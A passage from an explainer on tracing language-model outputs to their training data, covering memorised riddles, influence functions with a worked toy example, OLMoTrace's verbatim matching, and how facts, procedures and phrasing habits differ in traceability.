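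But Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still answered 86% of the altered ones correctly. A memorised riddle therefore makes the famous answer more likely but not inevitable, and a model's ability to detect the changed words also matters. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the responses used a thinking mode, but they changed that setting only for Qwen, so different defaults could account for some of Gemini's lead.

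The questions may also mislead the models. Many still end with "How is this possible?", which implies that there is still a puzzle to solve, and a model might reasonably guess that the user had mistyped a famous riddle. Asking the models to repeat the question before answering would help show whether they misread it or assumed it contained a mistake. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) also alters riddles and logic puzzles until they are trivial, and adds versions reworded to steer the model toward the right answer. If a slight rewording restores the right answer, the model was able to solve the puzzle, but the familiar wording kept it from doing so.

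### Influence functions

Frequency counts can suggest that a kind of text matters, but not which documents affected a particular answer. Influence functions estimate this without retraining the model. They ask how the probability of an answer would change if one training document counted slightly more or less in the loss. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, a document $z$ and its weight $\epsilon$,

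$$\frac{d \log p(y \mid x)}{d\epsilon} = \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p(z)$$

The first term is the change in the weights that would make the answer more probable, and the last term is the change that would make the document more probable. If the two changes point in similar directions, the document supports the answer. The middle term, $H^{-1}$, is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. It corrects for the rest of the corpus, which constrains some combinations of weights more tightly than others. Without $H^{-1}$, the formula would be the dot product that gives the effect of a single training step.

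The formula is accurate only for small changes. Suppose a corpus has 100 one-word documents, 60 containing "river" and 40 containing "thief", and the model learns a single probability of 0.6 for "river". The formula predicts that counting one "river" document twice raises the log-probability of "river" by 0.0067. Retraining changes the probability to 61/101, which raises the log-probability by 0.0066. But for deleting all 60 "river" documents, the summed predictions lower the log-probability by only 0.4. That would leave "river" with a probability of 0.40, but the true result is zero. If many documents contain the same fact, each one can have little influence even though together they are essential.

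For a large model, $H$ would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which developers of large models rarely reach. The results are therefore better for ranking documents than for predicting exactly how the model would behave if it had been trained without them.

Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to rank a sample of pretraining documents by their estimated influence on two Cohere language models' answers to factual and simple mathematical questions. The most influential documents often contained the answer to a factual question but usually not the answer to a mathematical one. Different factual questions depended on different documents, whereas documents that influenced one mathematical problem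 tended to influence others that used the same method with different numbers. Many of these documents described or carried out that method, sometimes in code.

So a model that calculates the slope of a line seems to draw on many documents that show how to calculate slopes, and probably isn't recalling that particular slope. This is encouraging for unfamiliar inputs, because a procedure can work on numbers that never appeared in the corpus. But the sample covered only a small part of the pretraining data, so some answers may have appeared in documents the team didn't examine. The questions were also fairly simple and used common methods. McCoy's cipher results suggest that a model may learn a procedure reliably only for cases that appear often in the corpus.

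A document that contains a fact is not necessarily one that taught it to the model. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a faster method of attribution, defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to produce a fact, but the benchmark it uses scores a method on whether it finds abstracts that express the fact. The model could have already learned the fact elsewhere, and documents that never state it could still help the model express it. Removing the top-ranked documents and retraining would be a better test.

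### Verbatim matches

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, looks for something simpler. As Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe it, the tool traces a model's output back to trillions of training tokens. It works on the institute's open models because their full training data are public. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the main steps:

1. Split the output into tokens.
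2. From the start of each word, find the longest run of text that also appears in the corpus.
3. Adjust the ends of the run so that it doesn't break a word or run past a delimiter, such as a full stop or line break.
4. Discard any run that lies inside a longer one.

The tool then ranks the documents that contain the remaining runs by how well their words match the output. The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that begins there. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so about 43 comparisons would be enough to find a phrase even in the 5.93 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3.

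In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a short biography of the singer Celine Dion breaks into several matches with the training corpus. One contains her date of birth, and another, about the win that launched her career, ends at "the 1988". These matches break off mid-sentence, so the model may have written a new passage out of familiar pieces. A biography copied whole from one document would also produce several matches, because a match can't run past a full stop, but each would be a complete sentence.

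A match proves that the corpus contains the words, but not that the model copied them from the matching document or that the document affected the output. In a corpus this large, short matches are almost unavoidable. If people write each token of a phrase with a probability of 0.1, an eight-token phrase should occur about 59,000 times in 5.93 trillion tokens, even if nobody copies anyone else. A 20-token phrase should occur less than once in ten million such corpora. A long match is therefore much better evidence of memorisation, which is why Nasr and colleagues required 50 tokens when they looked for memorised text after ChatGPT stopped repeating a word. Even then, the passage may appear in thousands of documents, and the match doesn't show which of them influenced the output.

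An output without a match isn't necessarily original either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each changed name interrupts a match, so a long snippet breaks into short pieces that many programs share. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a 100-point measure of how highly each ranked the true source. It outperformed the rival only on very short snippets, which seldom contained a changed name.

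### Facts, procedures and habits of phrasing

A model can learn a fact, a procedure and a habit of phrasing from the same corpus, but evidence that it learned one isn't evidence that it learned the others. GPT-4, for example, had learned what a shift cipher is but couldn't reliably carry out the procedure for a shift of 10. When it failed, it still wrote fluent English, sometimes borrowing a famous line, because it could still draw on the habits of phrasing in its corpus.

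Facts, procedures and habits of phrasing also leave different traces. Searching for a fact's subject and answer will often find the relevant documents, and removing them can remove the fact. A procedure may depend on thousands of worked examples, none containing the answer in question, so verbatim search is of little use and influence functions are more suitable. A habit of phrasing is the hardest to trace. Marks and colleagues note that assistants sometimes describe themselves as "chuckling" at a joke or "taking another look" at code, and attribute this to people in the pretraining data. OLMoTrace would find such phrases in any large corpus, but the matches couldn't show whether the model learned the habit from people's writing, chatbot transcripts on the web, or example responses in fine-tuning.

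*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that bland wording usually comes from developers' choices rather than from the corpus, such as sampling at low temperature, training that rewards generic phrasing, and using the same assistant prompt everywhere. Researchers could check this in open models by counting a phrase separately in the pretraining, midtraining and post-training data, then measuring its probability in the same context at the checkpoint saved after each stage. If the probability rose only after fine-tuning, the phrase's frequency on web pages would not explain why the assistant uses it so often.
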